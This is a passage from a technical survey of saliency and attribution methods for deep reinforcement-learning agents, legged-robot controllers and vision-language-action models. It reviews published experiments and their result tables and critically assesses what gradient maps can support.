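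One Seaquest agent learned to earn a high reward by staying within a narrow band of water and shooting left or right at whatever appeared there. The gradient map for the branch that compares actions strongly marked a fish at the submarine's depth and hardly marked two others. Rosynski and colleagues describe the behaviour as learned by heart and predict that the agent would fail if the fish took different routes. They did not report testing this prediction.

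The maps also revealed two programming errors in another agent, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the network's two branches. The errors were not apparent from the agent's score of 3,000 to 3,500 points, which was similar to that of a comparable network, but the gradients in the value branch were strong and chaotic, which showed where to look. A third use of the maps was to check early whether an agent was learning at all. One method produced recognisable objects after 325 games, while the rewards showed progress only after about 1,500.

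The gradient maps did not explain individual actions. When the submarine swam towards or away from a fish, even the methods designed to be specific to an action did not single out that fish. The value branch responded to the oxygen gauge as the oxygen ran out, although the agent had never learned to surface. A policy network can therefore contain information about danger without using it to choose an action.

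### Inputs that matter to every action

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA, the method behind the chess maps described earlier, to explain individual actions. Its score has two parts. The first, *specificity*, is $\Delta p$, the fall in the softmax probability $p$ of the chosen action when an input is removed. Specificity is close to zero for inputs that matter about equally to every move, such as White's queen in the chess example.

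The other part, *relevance*, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ to measure how far the removal shifts a softmax over the remaining actions alone. A harmonic mean combines the two parts, so a large shift lowers the score:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose that a driving agent estimates values of 2 for braking, 1 for changing lanes and 0 for driving on, so it brakes.

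| Input removed | Values afterwards | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, which makes everything worse | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car ahead | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Truck in the next lane | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The fog correctly gets a score of zero. The right score for the truck is less clear. Without the truck, the agent would change lanes, so the truck is the reason it brakes *instead of changing lanes*. The relevance term still lowers the truck's score, here only from 0.58 to 0.55, but it would lower it more if the other actions' values shifted further.

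Puri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a black pawn whose removal makes an alternative bishop move more attractive, and count the pawn as irrelevant to the move the engine played. But the pawn helps explain why the engine rejected the bishop move, so whether the relevance term is useful depends on the question being asked.

### Predicting the action from its attributions

Chen and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human judge: if attributions explain an action, a simple rule should be able to recover the action from them. In Pac-Man, the rule works as follows:

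1. For each food pellet, calculate its attribution for each of the four moves.
2. Assign the pellet to the move for which its attribution is highest.
3. Count the pellets within a certain distance of Pac-Man, and predict the move that received the most.

The *agreement score* is the share of frames in which this prediction matches the agent's move. For other games, the test uses different objects, such as bricks in Breakout, and different measures of distance.

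| Game | Removing each input | SARFA | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, from a grid of positions | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Pac-Man, from images | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

On the grid version of Pac-Man, the gradient methods scored barely above 0.25, the score expected from choosing one of the four moves at random. An input there is 1 if a square contains a pellet and 0 if not, so removing a pellet is a large change, and the slope at 1 may be a poor guide to its effect. On the image-based games, the gap between the gradient methods and removing inputs was small, and in Space Invaders the plain gradient had the highest score. Chen and colleagues' preference for removing inputs is therefore based mostly on one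 game.

A low score on this test can also result from the rule itself. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so adding all the attributions for each move to that move's output at the baseline reproduces the network's outputs and therefore its choice. The rule, however, discards the size of the attributions, ignores distant pellets and leaves out ghosts. It tests whether the attributions to nearby pellets favor the agent's move, which is narrower than testing whether the attributions are correct.

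### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used these maps. Among 90 papers that cited the main methods, they found 11 that drew conclusions about agents from maps, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers took the marked areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of these was among the 21 based on Jacobian maps.

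Some claims could not be tested as stated, such as one that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form that states which object is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims with ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets an experimenter move objects or change the score directly. These changes keep every frame realistic, unlike blurring a frame or moving it along the gradient.

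In Breakout, agents were claimed to learn to aim the ball at a *tunnel*, a gap in the wall that lets the ball bounce along the top and destroy many bricks. If so, moving the tunnel should move the area of high saliency with it. Shifting the bricks left weakened the saliency around the tunnel, and shifting them right strengthened it. Moving the ball and paddle to the other side as well did not restore the pattern. The agent may have learned to exploit tunnels in certain places, but the map does not support the claim that it can aim at them in general.

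In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed only this number, by fixing it, resetting it at intervals, replacing it with random values or making it count down. All four changes altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier. The map had therefore correctly marked the score as an input that the policy depended on, but it didn't indicate how much harm a change to the score would do. Saliency stayed similar across changes that had very different effects on play, and the reported correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were at most 0.29.

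The last claim came from watching Amidar videos, in which enemies near the player seemed more salient. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and the saliency obtained by masking objects was at most 0.063 in magnitude. For Jacobian saliency, they report a slope and correlation of exactly zero for all five enemies, which may mean that the measurement registered nothing. The test still refutes the impression that nearby enemies are more salient. It doesn't show whether the agent avoids them, because that would require measuring its actions.

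These experiments are strong evidence against the explanations people based on the maps, and weaker evidence against the maps themselves. A Jacobian map can accurately record the slopes at one frame even if the policy has no concept of a tunnel. The mistake is assuming that the policy divides the screen into the same objects as the viewer does, and that a slope at one frame describes a strategy for the whole game.

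### Training a policy to have readable gradients

Blurring gives clearer maps but takes too long for some uses. In a driving simulation that delivered a frame every 0.05 seconds, Xing and colleagues needed 0.97 seconds for a blur map and 0.0021 seconds for a gradient map. Their solution was to train a new policy whose gradient maps are readable. It minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,B_i \le 0.1} G_i \;+\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}\big)$$

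$B_i$ is the score of input $i$ in the old policy's blur map, and $G_i$ is its score in the new policy's gradient map. Each map is scaled so that its largest value is 1. The first term penalises gradients where the blur map's scores are close to 0. The second term, called *policy distillation*, keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones.

Map quality was measured on a small grid task in which a red agent has to fetch a green object. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen input belonging to the agent or the green object scores higher than a randomly chosen empty one.

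| Policy | Map | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gradient | 0.840 |
| Original | Integrated gradients | 0.900 |
| Original | Guided backpropagation | 0.993 |
| Original | Blur | 0.989 |
| Retrained | Gradient | 0.997 |

The average total saliency on empty squares fell from 278 to zero. The original policies solved the grid task every time, averaged 320 points in Breakout and drove smoothly in the simulator, and the retrained ones performed similarly. In the grid and driving tasks, the retrained policies were also much more robust than the originals to four kinds of adversarial attack, which add small disturbances to the input. Distillation without the gradient penalty helped only slightly.

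The robustness result suggests that the penalty changed how the policy responds to its input, not just how the map looks. The evidence is not conclusive, because these attacks use gradients to find harmful disturbances, and flattening the gradient can make that search fail without removing the weakness. The map also explains the retrained policy, which may differ internally from the original. The AUC treats empty squares as unimportant, although a policy should arguably respond if an obstacle appeared in one.

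The quantity that they differentiate has a further blind spot. Their gradient map is

$$\Big|\sum_a \pi_a \frac{\partial \pi_a}{\partial x_i}\Big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big|\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_a \pi_a^2\Big|$$

before scaling, which measures how an input affects the policy's certainty. When two actions are equally likely and no others are possible, this is zero for every input, including one that would tip the choice. The log-odds of the two actions would not have this problem.

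A more recent training method, from *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps only the input pixels with the largest value gradients and masks the rest. This is meant to steer the network towards parts of the image that matter for how the scene changes. The mask could hide an important object if saturation gives that object a small gradient.

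### Following attributions through training

Most of this work looked at a few frames from fully trained agents. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) instead added up the scores of all the pixels in each object, averaged them over a fixed set of 50 frames and tracked each object's share during training. They call these shares "attention", but the shares are unrelated to attention weights. The scores come mainly from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backward through the network while preserving the total. The main findings also held with gradients, smoothed gradients and blurring.

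Ten agents were trained with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, the attribution of all the agents soon shifted from the bricks and the displayed score towards the ball and paddle, before their scores rose much. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, ended with about 60 percent of their attribution on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for those trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

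Selder and colleagues tested the resulting prediction by changing the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their performance, while the others were hardly affected. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. QR-DQN had scored about the same as A2C and PPO, roughly 400, so the ordinary score would not have shown that QR-DQN depended on brick colour.

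The difference between 60 and 20 percent may partly come from which output was attributed. The number of remaining bricks affects the value of every action, as the queen does in chess, so a network that outputs values should respond to bricks even if they don't affect its choice. The evidence that the bricks mattered to behaviour comes from the recolouring test. That test involved only two algorithms of each type, so it is too early to conclude that a large attribution share for one object generally predicts fragility.

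A second experiment used Pong with two balls. When agents were rewarded only for the first ball, their attribution was highest on that ball but still noticeable on the second. When bouncing the second ball off the paddle also earned a reward, the second ball received the larger share of attribution. Selder and colleagues then gave agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball with the larger share, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference. Agents never rewarded for the second ball still sometimes chased it.

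Someone must list the objects beforehand, and the method can miss relations between them. For example, a Pong policy may depend on the distance between the ball and the paddle, but the method can only score the ball and the paddle separately.

### Checks against known mechanisms

All these studies are hard to check because nobody knows how the agent really chooses its actions. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) took a step towards a known answer by rebuilding the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly matches a standard emulator on 64 games. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index. Replacing this step with a smooth approximation puts the entire gradient on the cannon, with opposite signs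 for left and right.

In this example the cause is certain and the gradient still misses it, so a blank map is not good evidence that an input had no effect. Maier and colleagues have not yet compared attribution methods or studied a trained agent, so the console example does not show which maps of policies are correct.

Different explanations can also pass the same test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three attribution methods to neural policies that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the location with the highest gradient score changed the next decision in about half of all steps. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did almost as well, but the three methods emphasised different kinds of input. Comparing trained networks with randomly initialised ones also showed that part of the pattern in one type of network came from its architecture rather than from learning.

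### What a map can support

How much a map can prove depends on the claim. A gradient map on its own supports a statement about small changes to the pixels of one frame. Each broader claim needs an experiment that could show it to be false:

| Claim | Suitable experiment |
|---|---|
| The policy uses this object | Move or recolour the object and compare the actions |
| The object explains this choice | Measure its effect on the difference between two actions |
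| The agent has learned a general concept | Recreate the situation elsewhere on the screen |
| The agent has memorised a routine | Change the opponents' routes and let it play on |
| The policy ignores this object | Make large changes to it in many different situations |

The last claim is the hardest to establish, because a gradient can be zero for reasons unrelated to the object's importance. For the other claims, a map saves work by helping researchers choose which of thousands of possible experiments to run first. The best example is the brick-colour test, where the attributions suggested a specific weakness and changing the game confirmed it.

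## Robot controllers and vision-language-action models

Controllers for walking robots usually take named physical quantities as input, so one can interpret their attributions much like those of the motorway policy. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also take images and a written instruction, and many produce an action by refining random noise over many steps. The additional inputs and the repeated refinement both make VLA gradients harder to compute and interpret.

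### The Jacobian as a feedback gain

A controller without a camera typically reads a *state vector*, a list of quantities such as joint angles, joint velocities and the tilt of the body. Near a state $x^*$ where it outputs $u^*$, its output is approximately

$$u \approx u^* + J\,(x - x^*)$$

Control engineers call $J$ a matrix of *feedback gains*. Each entry is the correction to one command per unit of deviation in one state variable. Engineers also calculate such matrices from physical models, without neural networks, and inspect them entry by entry. *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019) shows the matrix for the four-legged robot ANYmal standing on all its feet. The joint velocity commands depend strongly on the body's velocity, because the joints must move with the body to keep the feet still. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes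 a training method that aims to give a neural policy the feedback gains that would stabilise the gait at each moment.

A gain also affects what the robot observes next. In the motorway example, braking rises by 0.4 for each metre per second of excess speed. If the policy acts ten times a second and the gap hardly changes, 96 percent of the excess speed remains after one step. With a gain of 15, a car going 1 metre per second too fast would be going 0.5 metres per second too slow after one step, and would then alternate between braking and accelerating. With a gain above 20, these swings would grow.

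### A penalty on large gains

Xie and colleagues' penalty on the squared entries of $J$ is a way to prevent such jitter. The usual alternative is to lower the reward when the action changes a lot between steps, but the strength of that penalty needs tuning for each motion. Xie and colleagues compared the methods by the percentage of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control:

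| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Medium penalty on action changes | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Strong penalty on action changes | 1.5 | failed | 0.5 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Penalty on $J$ in one random direction | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |

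With an ordinary network, the Jacobian penalty made each training iteration take about 1.5 times as long, and training needed almost twice as many iterations. The Linear Policy Net avoids most of this extra training time because it outputs the Jacobian directly. It did worst on the backflip, perhaps because the penalty covers only how the action changes with the state. In a backflip, the action also has to change quickly with time.

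The last row is less informative than it looks. That method penalises $\lVert J^\top(a-\mu)\rVert^2$, where $a-\mu$ is exploration noise with a variance of 0.01, so the penalty averages $0.01\,\lVert J\rVert^2$. Xie and colleagues gave it the same weight as the full penalty, which made it about a hundred times weaker if they computed it as written.

Reading the learned matrices one gain at a time also has a limit, because much of the control lies in combinations of joints. The simulated character has 28 joints, but it walked just as well when the researchers replaced each matrix with a rank-14 approximation, which allows only 14 independent patterns of correction. With rank 2 it still walked, though less well.

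For a physical Spot robot with an arm, Xie and colleagues computed the matrices in advance and ran no neural network during the motion. Such a controller is linear in the state at each moment, so its gains give exact attributions.

### Ranking a walking robot's sensors

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used integrated gradients to find out which sensors a four-legged robot needs. Their simulated robot received 64 numbers in nine groups, such as joint positions and foot contacts. For each number $x_i$, they computed

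$$G_i = \sum_j \left| \frac{x_i}{25} \sum_{k=1}^{25} \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial x_i}\Big(\frac{k}{25}\,x\Big) \right|$$

which is the size of its attribution from a baseline of zero, added up over all action components $j$. They subtracted the average score, set negative results to zero, and averaged the rest over time and within each group.

Joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's linear velocity and its angular velocity together received about 80 percent of the total attribution for trotting, bounding and getting up after a fall. Yu and colleagues trained new policies to test this ranking. Policies given only these four groups of inputs reached 94 to 99 percent of the full policies' performance. Policies given only the other five groups trotted at 12 percent of the full policies' forward speed and bounded at 6 percent.

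This is strong evidence that the four groups suffice, although the policies trained on them started training from hand-picked poses, while the full policies started from random ones. The evidence that the other groups are unimportant is weaker. On the getting-up task, the policy that the researchers selected from those trained on the five low-ranked groups did about as well as the others, though training succeeded much less often. Many of the inputs overlap. For example, joint angles determine where the feet are relative to the body, so a network can rely on either the joint angles or the foot positions.

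The choice of baseline also affects the scores. A baseline of zero never occurs for the gravity vector, which always has length 1. While the robot trots upright, the vertical component stays near −1 and provides almost no new information, but it can still receive a large score because it differs from zero. The ranking also leaves out a clock signal that sets the rhythm of the gait. When Yu and colleagues included it, the clock received 28 percent of the importance for trotting and 38 percent for bounding, more than any group of sensors.

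*HWC-Loco* (2025) reports a similar analysis of a humanoid robot. An encoding of the *zero moment point*, the point on the ground about which the robot has no tendency to tip, ranked highest. Estimated velocity ranked second for the policy that recovers from a loss of balance. The paper concludes that the robot prioritises stability, but the ranking supports only the weaker claim that this encoding has a large effect on the actions. Absolute importance does not show whether that effect keeps the robot upright.

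### From joint torques to the hand

A robot arm has several motors, and the same torque can move the hand a long way at one joint and hardly at all at another. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, therefore weighted each joint by its effect on the hand. If $R_{ij}$ is the attribution of input $i$ to the torque $\tau_j$, and $\Delta p_j$ is the distance the hand moves when only that torque acts, the combined score is

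$$R_i = \sum_j \alpha_j R_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_j \propto \frac{\Delta p_j}{\tau_j}$$

The weights solve the problem of units when one number summarises an action with several parts, but they don't preserve direction. If two torques push the hand in opposite directions, their scores add up instead of cancelling. Kim and Choi also reversed the sign of negative torques before dividing up the credit, because their propagation rules were designed for positive outputs.

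The researchers' policies received a camera image and the arm's joint positions and velocities. The image's share of the attribution was high at the start of each movement, then fell as the joint positions' share rose. This makes sense because only the image could show which of several starting conditions applied. When the researchers moved the target during a movement, the image's share rose again.

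The heat maps also marked parts of the image that were irrelevant to the task, most strongly when a simulated robot opened a door, yet the robot succeeded. Kim and Choi conclude that a policy can complete a task without relying on the relevant parts of the image. The maps suggest this, but Kim and Choi could have tested it by covering the marked areas.

### Why VLAs are harder to attribute

A VLA combines inputs that have no common unit or natural baseline. An image becomes hundreds of tokens, the instruction becomes a few, and the robot's state may be a single token. The result of comparing the total scores of the image and the instruction therefore depends heavily on how one normalises the scores.

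Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, which works for self-attention because those matrices are square. In cross-attention, the queries come from the planned-action tokens and the keys from the image and instruction tokens. These two sequences differ in length, so each matrix is rectangular, and rollout cannot multiply two rectangular matrices of the same shape.

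A further difficulty is the *flow-matching decoder*, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how this works in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. During training, the program mixes noise $w_0$ with a demonstrated action sequence $w_1$:

$$w_t = (1-t)\,w_0 + t\,w_1$$

The network receives this mixture, the time $t$ and the encoded observation $c$, and learns to predict the direction $w_1 - w_0$. To produce an action, it starts from fresh noise and takes $T$ small steps along its own predictions $v$:

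$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \frac{1}{T}\,v(w_k, t_k, c)$$

The observation enters at every step, both directly and through the draft $w_k$ that earlier steps produced. The derivative therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{dw_{k+1}}{dc} = \Big(I + \frac{1}{T}\frac{\partial v}{\partial w}\Big)\frac{dw_k}{dc} + \frac{1}{T}\frac{\partial v}{\partial c}$$

Freezing the draft at each step and adding up only the direct effects avoids differentiating through the whole chain, but it can overstate an input's influence on the final action. For example, suppose the observation determines a single correct action $m$. A perfectly trained network then predicts $v = (m-w)/(1-t)$, and the final action is $m$, so its slope with respect to $m$ is 1. With four steps, however, the direct effects are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2.08, and with 32 steps they add up to 4.06. These sums are too large because later steps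 overwrite most of what earlier ones did. If every input acts only through $m$, all scores grow by the same factor and the ranking is unchanged. But an input that affects only the early steps is scored for an influence that has mostly disappeared from the final action.

### How GRAF-VLA computes its scores

Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, designed an attribution method for such decoders and tested it on a small VLA called Evo-1. The model has a vision-language *backbone*, which encodes the images and the instruction as 1,024 tokens. A decoder then refines 50 future actions over 32 steps. The method works as follows:

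1. Add up the squared outputs of the decoder over all steps, with each incoming draft frozen. This gives the target $\phi = \sum_k \lVert f(w_k, c, k)\rVert^2$, where $f$ is the decoder's output at one step.
2. Run one backward pass to get the derivative of $\phi$ with respect to every attention weight. Multiply each weight by its derivative and replace negative products with zero.
3. Combine the heads within each layer, then weight the layers. Layers with larger gradients count more, and so do later layers.
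4. In the backbone, where the attention matrices are square, pass the scores from layer to layer to get one score per token.
5. In the decoder, add the layers' scores within each refinement step, normalise them and average over the 32 steps.
6. Standardise the two sets of scores and combine them, then normalise image patches and words separately.
7. For the robot's state, apply gradient × input to its individual numbers and drop negative scores. Scale the result by the relevance that the decoder's attention gives to the state token.

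The derivative in step 2 already contains the token's value, so multiplying it by the attention weight gives the frozen-attention score described earlier. An input that acts only by changing where a head attends therefore receives no attribution at that head. Removing negative products also breaks completeness and hides any patch that reduces the action's size, such as one showing an obstacle that makes the arm slow down.

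Squaring the outputs gives more weight to steps with large outputs. Early outputs also depend strongly on the random noise, so the scores can change with the noise even when the observation stays the same. Agrawal and colleagues used the same noise for all the methods they compared.

Step 6 weights the backbone at 0.9 and the decoder at 0.1, so the final map comes mostly from ordinary self-attention, although the method's main novelty is its treatment of the decoder. The same step normalises the image and instruction scores separately, so one cannot tell from them whether the image or the instruction mattered more.

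*Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) uses a simpler form of gradient-weighted attention for a planner that selects one action at a time. It differentiates the logit of the selected action while holding the planner's memory of earlier actions fixed. The resulting map shows how the current decision depends on attention to the image and leaves out anything earlier steps stored in memory.

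### Masking and insertion tests

A *masking test* removes the parts of the input that an attribution ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the robot should then fail. An *insertion test* keeps only those parts, and the robot should still succeed if the ranking is good. Agrawal and colleagues removed image patches just after the vision encoder's first layer, let the robot act on the altered input, and ranked the patches again at each new observation.

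They compared their method with random patches and with an attention-only map adapted from *Look Before Acting* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That map averages the attention from action tokens to image tokens, and Luo and colleagues used it to discard irrelevant parts of the image. They ran the tests on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks such as turning a tap, and LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

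| Change to the image | Random | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% removed | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, top 30% removed | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% removed | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, top 30% removed | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
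| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, only top 70% kept | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

On Meta-World, GRAF-VLA was clearly best when the test removed or kept a small part of the image. On LIBERO, attention from the early layers worked better than GRAF-VLA at small fractions, but GRAF-VLA matched or beat it once the test kept at least half of the patches. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's two cameras may let the policy compensate for patches missing from one view.

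Tuning is another possible explanation. GRAF-VLA's settings were chosen by its success rates in these same kinds of test, using 30 percent of patches on Meta-World and 50 percent on LIBERO, while the attention-only map was not tuned. The final tests used different random seeds, so the results are not simply overfitted to particular episodes. But the settings favour the kind of test in which the method did well, and on LIBERO its results improve around the fraction used for tuning.

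Some maps also highlighted image corners unrelated to the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of vision transformers to store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own. A high score for such a patch's token doesn't mean that the pixels there matter. The researchers expect that removing these patches would change little, but they have not tested this.

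### Why single-step and closed-loop tests disagree

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a single-step test. The robot acted on the intact image, and at each new observation they calculated how much its planned actions would have changed without the top patches. The attention-only map did slightly better on this measure. Removing its top 20 percent of patches changed the actions by an average of 15.12 on Meta-World, compared with 14.75 for GRAF-VLA, and by 3.93 on LIBERO, compared with 3.50. In the insertion version, GRAF-VLA did better on Meta-World when 20 percent of the patches remained, and the attention-only map did better from 40 percent upwards.

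Success in the *closed loop*, where each action affects the next observation, depends on how the errors caused by the missing patches add up over successive movements. Suppose removing one set of patches shifts each of 20 movements by 1 centimetre in a random direction along a line. The errors partly cancel, and the hand typically ends up about 4.5 centimetres off. If removing another set shifts every movement 0.5 centimetres to the left, the hand ends up 10 centimetres off. The single-step test ranks the first set as more important, but removing the second is more likely to make the robot miss the object.

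Averaging over all observations also ignores when a change occurs. A large change may do no harm while the arm crosses empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp. The robot also executes only the first 14 or 15 of the 50 planned actions before it takes a new observation, so a distance computed over the whole plan includes many movements that never happen.

How much a change in individual actions lowers a policy's success rate also depends on how well the policy can recover. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four policies that follow written directions through buildings. They blurred the images that each policy had stored from earlier in the route. The blurring substantially changed the individual actions of one policy, CorrectNav, but its success rate fell only from 56 to 36 percent with 90 percent of the stored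 images blurred. AwareVLN was less sensitive at single steps, yet its success rate fell from 58 to 16 percent.

A closed-loop test therefore gives better evidence about whether an input matters to completing a task, but a single-step test is better for measuring the input's effect on a particular action, because it compares two actions from the same situation.

### Does the action depend on the instruction?

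The word scores in *GRAF-VLA* often changed with the stage of the task. When the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate, the highest score moved from "bowl" to "plate" as the arm approached. At the start, however, the image map mostly marked a bottle. In another task, the robot had to place a bottle in a basket, but "basket" never received a high score. *GRAF-VLA* infers that information about the basket came from the image. Removing the word from the instruction would test this more directly.

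Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways. They substituted synonyms, used more general terms, reversed directions, named objects absent from the scene, or left the instruction empty. They then used attribution patching to estimate how each layer of the decoder transmitted the effect of these changes, measured by the error in the predicted direction $v$.

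In GR00T, reversing a direction, such as changing "left plate" to "right plate", had the largest effect in the early layers. Naming an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one, which suggests that the model hardly used the noun to identify the object. One likely reason is that both models had received extra training on the ten test tasks, where the scene alone may show what to do. The result may not hold where several tasks are possible in the same scene.

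Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when they had reversed the instruction. A large effect therefore shows that the words influenced the action, but not that the robot would have gone to the other plate.

On a subset of layers, the gradient estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with activation patching results in GR00T, but only 0.089 in π0.5. GR00T's layer-by-layer results are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the gradient-based ranking of instruction changes in π0.5 is unreliable. Of those changes, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for reversed directions, while activation patching found a negative effect. The signs of the π0.5 estimates need particular care, as they did when features labeled by correlation moved that model's arm the wrong way.

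Reversing directions in GR00T also had a large effect on the output but hardly changed the overall pattern of similarities between its internal activations. So the size of a change in a network's activations can be a poor predictor of its effect on the action.

### Where in the network objects matter

Luo and colleagues examined how the influence of image tokens changes from layer to layer in three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and a model of their own. They calculated gradient-based scores for the image tokens at each layer, using 1,500 recorded robot trajectories. In early layers, the highest scores fell on the robot arm and the object it was handling, but in deeper layers the scores spread to less relevant areas.

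They then removed the tokens for the arm and the object at a single layer each time. Removing them in early layers greatly increased the error in the predicted action, but removing them in the deepest layers made little difference. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a loss of visual information in deep layers. A more benign explanation is that the action tokens may already have received the relevant information from the image tokens by then, so removing the image tokens has little effect.

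To remedy this, they fed features from a second vision model into the deep layers, and the resulting system outperformed earlier VLAs by 9.0 percent in simulation and 7.5 percent on real robots. This only partly supports the diagnosis, because the system also gained a vision model with 0.8 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by measuring the action tokens themselves. They covered the target object in the image and calculated the relative change in the action tokens' activations at each layer of π0.5. This change grew through the early and middle layers, then shrank in the late ones. Their method, STAR, carries part of the earlier layers' updates into the last third of the network without retraining. At layer 18, it increased the relative change from 0.056 to 0.087.

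To find out whether the action itself depended more on the object, they computed an *object-gradient score*. If $g(p)$ is the magnitude of the derivative at pixel $p$ of the action's projection on its own direction, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{object}} g(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{image}} g(p)}$$

The score rose in all five variants of LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. Attention maps hardly changed, so they would not have shown the difference.

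Success did not follow the score closely:

| Variant of LIBERO-PRO | π0.5 | π0.5 with STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Changed object appearance | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Swapped positions | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Changed task | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Changed surroundings | 65.8% | 65.0% |

Nearly all of the average gain came from the variant with changed tasks, and success fell slightly in three others even though the object-gradient score also rose there. A real robot succeeded in 19 of 40 trials with STAR and 17 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The object-gradient score is a share of gradient magnitudes, so it can also rise because the gradient shrinks elsewhere. A policy can depend strongly on an object and still respond to it in the wrong way.

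### Three attribution methods for navigation

Makowski and colleagues compared two attribution methods with human judgement. One method blurred groups of image tokens and recorded how much the planned path changed. The other applied integrated gradients to the average log-probability of the tokens that encode the action. For 200 decisions by the navigation policies, they marked the parts of the image that should matter for the next move and measured what fraction of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the marked areas.

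| Policy | Blurring, top 1% | Integrated gradients, top 1% | Blurring, top 50% | Integrated gradients, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Blurring agreed better with people on the most important pixels, but this advantage disappeared as the comparison included more of the image. For DualVLN, the agreement of integrated gradients hardly changed between the top 1 percent and the top 50 percent, as expected from a map that barely ranks the marked areas above the rest. Makowski and colleagues suggest that the gradient vanishes along the long path back through the model. Comparison with a map of random scores would have shown how much of the agreement was due to chance.

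As with localisation tests of image classifiers, agreement with the areas people marked does not show what the policy uses. Makowski and colleagues think the policies may rely on shortcuts, since a large share of the pixels that most affected the path lay outside those areas.

The third method, a *token activation map*, scores each image token by how strongly its internal representation points towards a given output word. It located objects such as stairs and doors well, but gave diffuse maps for "move forward". An object occupies a particular part of the image, but the reasons for moving forward may include open floor, the absence of obstacles and an instruction the robot has not yet completed.

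## Using attributions to test a policy

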